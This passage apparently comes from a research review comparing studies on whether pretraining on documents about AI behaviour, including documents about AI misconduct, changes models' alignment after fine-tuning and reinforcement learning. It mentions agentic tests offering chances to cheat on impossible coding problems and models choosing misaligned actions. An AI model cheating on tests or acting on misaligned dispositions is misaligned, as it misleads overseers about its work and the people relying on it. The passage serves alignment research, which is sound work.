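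On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On tests of chat behaviour, the two kinds of document led to similar results, both at least as good as no documents. On agentic tests, which included opportunities to cheat on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the questions closest to the documents, further reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the documents did.

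| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about AI | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | 340 million tokens, added late |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Choice between two given actions | The same, plus chat and agentic tests |

The two studies mostly agree on the one kind of test they share, so they conflict less than it seems from their headlines. The number of tokens probably doesn't explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues got a large effect from a similar number added late, although OpenAI's larger model may need more. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may be too few and that they tried only one kind of document.

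Both studies bear on the assumption that pretraining makes off-policy problems harmless, though neither compared on-policy with off-policy tuning data. The first implies that the content of pretraining matters more than its breadth. The second implies that a model that seems to have a good disposition may not act on it when working as an agent.

In both studies, training on documents about bad behaviour sometimes helped. After SFT and DPO, Tice and colleagues' model trained on such documents chose fewer misaligned actions than their model trained on ordinary text. Both groups suggest that later training may correct a fault more easily if the model has already learned about it. If so, examples of misconduct could be useful for the same reason as the false answers in self-report fine-tuning.

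Researchers at Anthropic found a more lasting effect in work that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. According to a summary by ice-ice-bear (2026), small Claude models with different early training went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Those that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout, including on a test of misconduct by agents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning wasn't aimed at harmlessness, which may be why the early differences didn't carry over in its models.

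Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Models trained on different specifications could learn different values from the same fine-tuning. This supports the idea that earlier training helps determine how models generalize from later examples, but it also means that two broadly pretrained models could learn different things from the same off-policy dataset.
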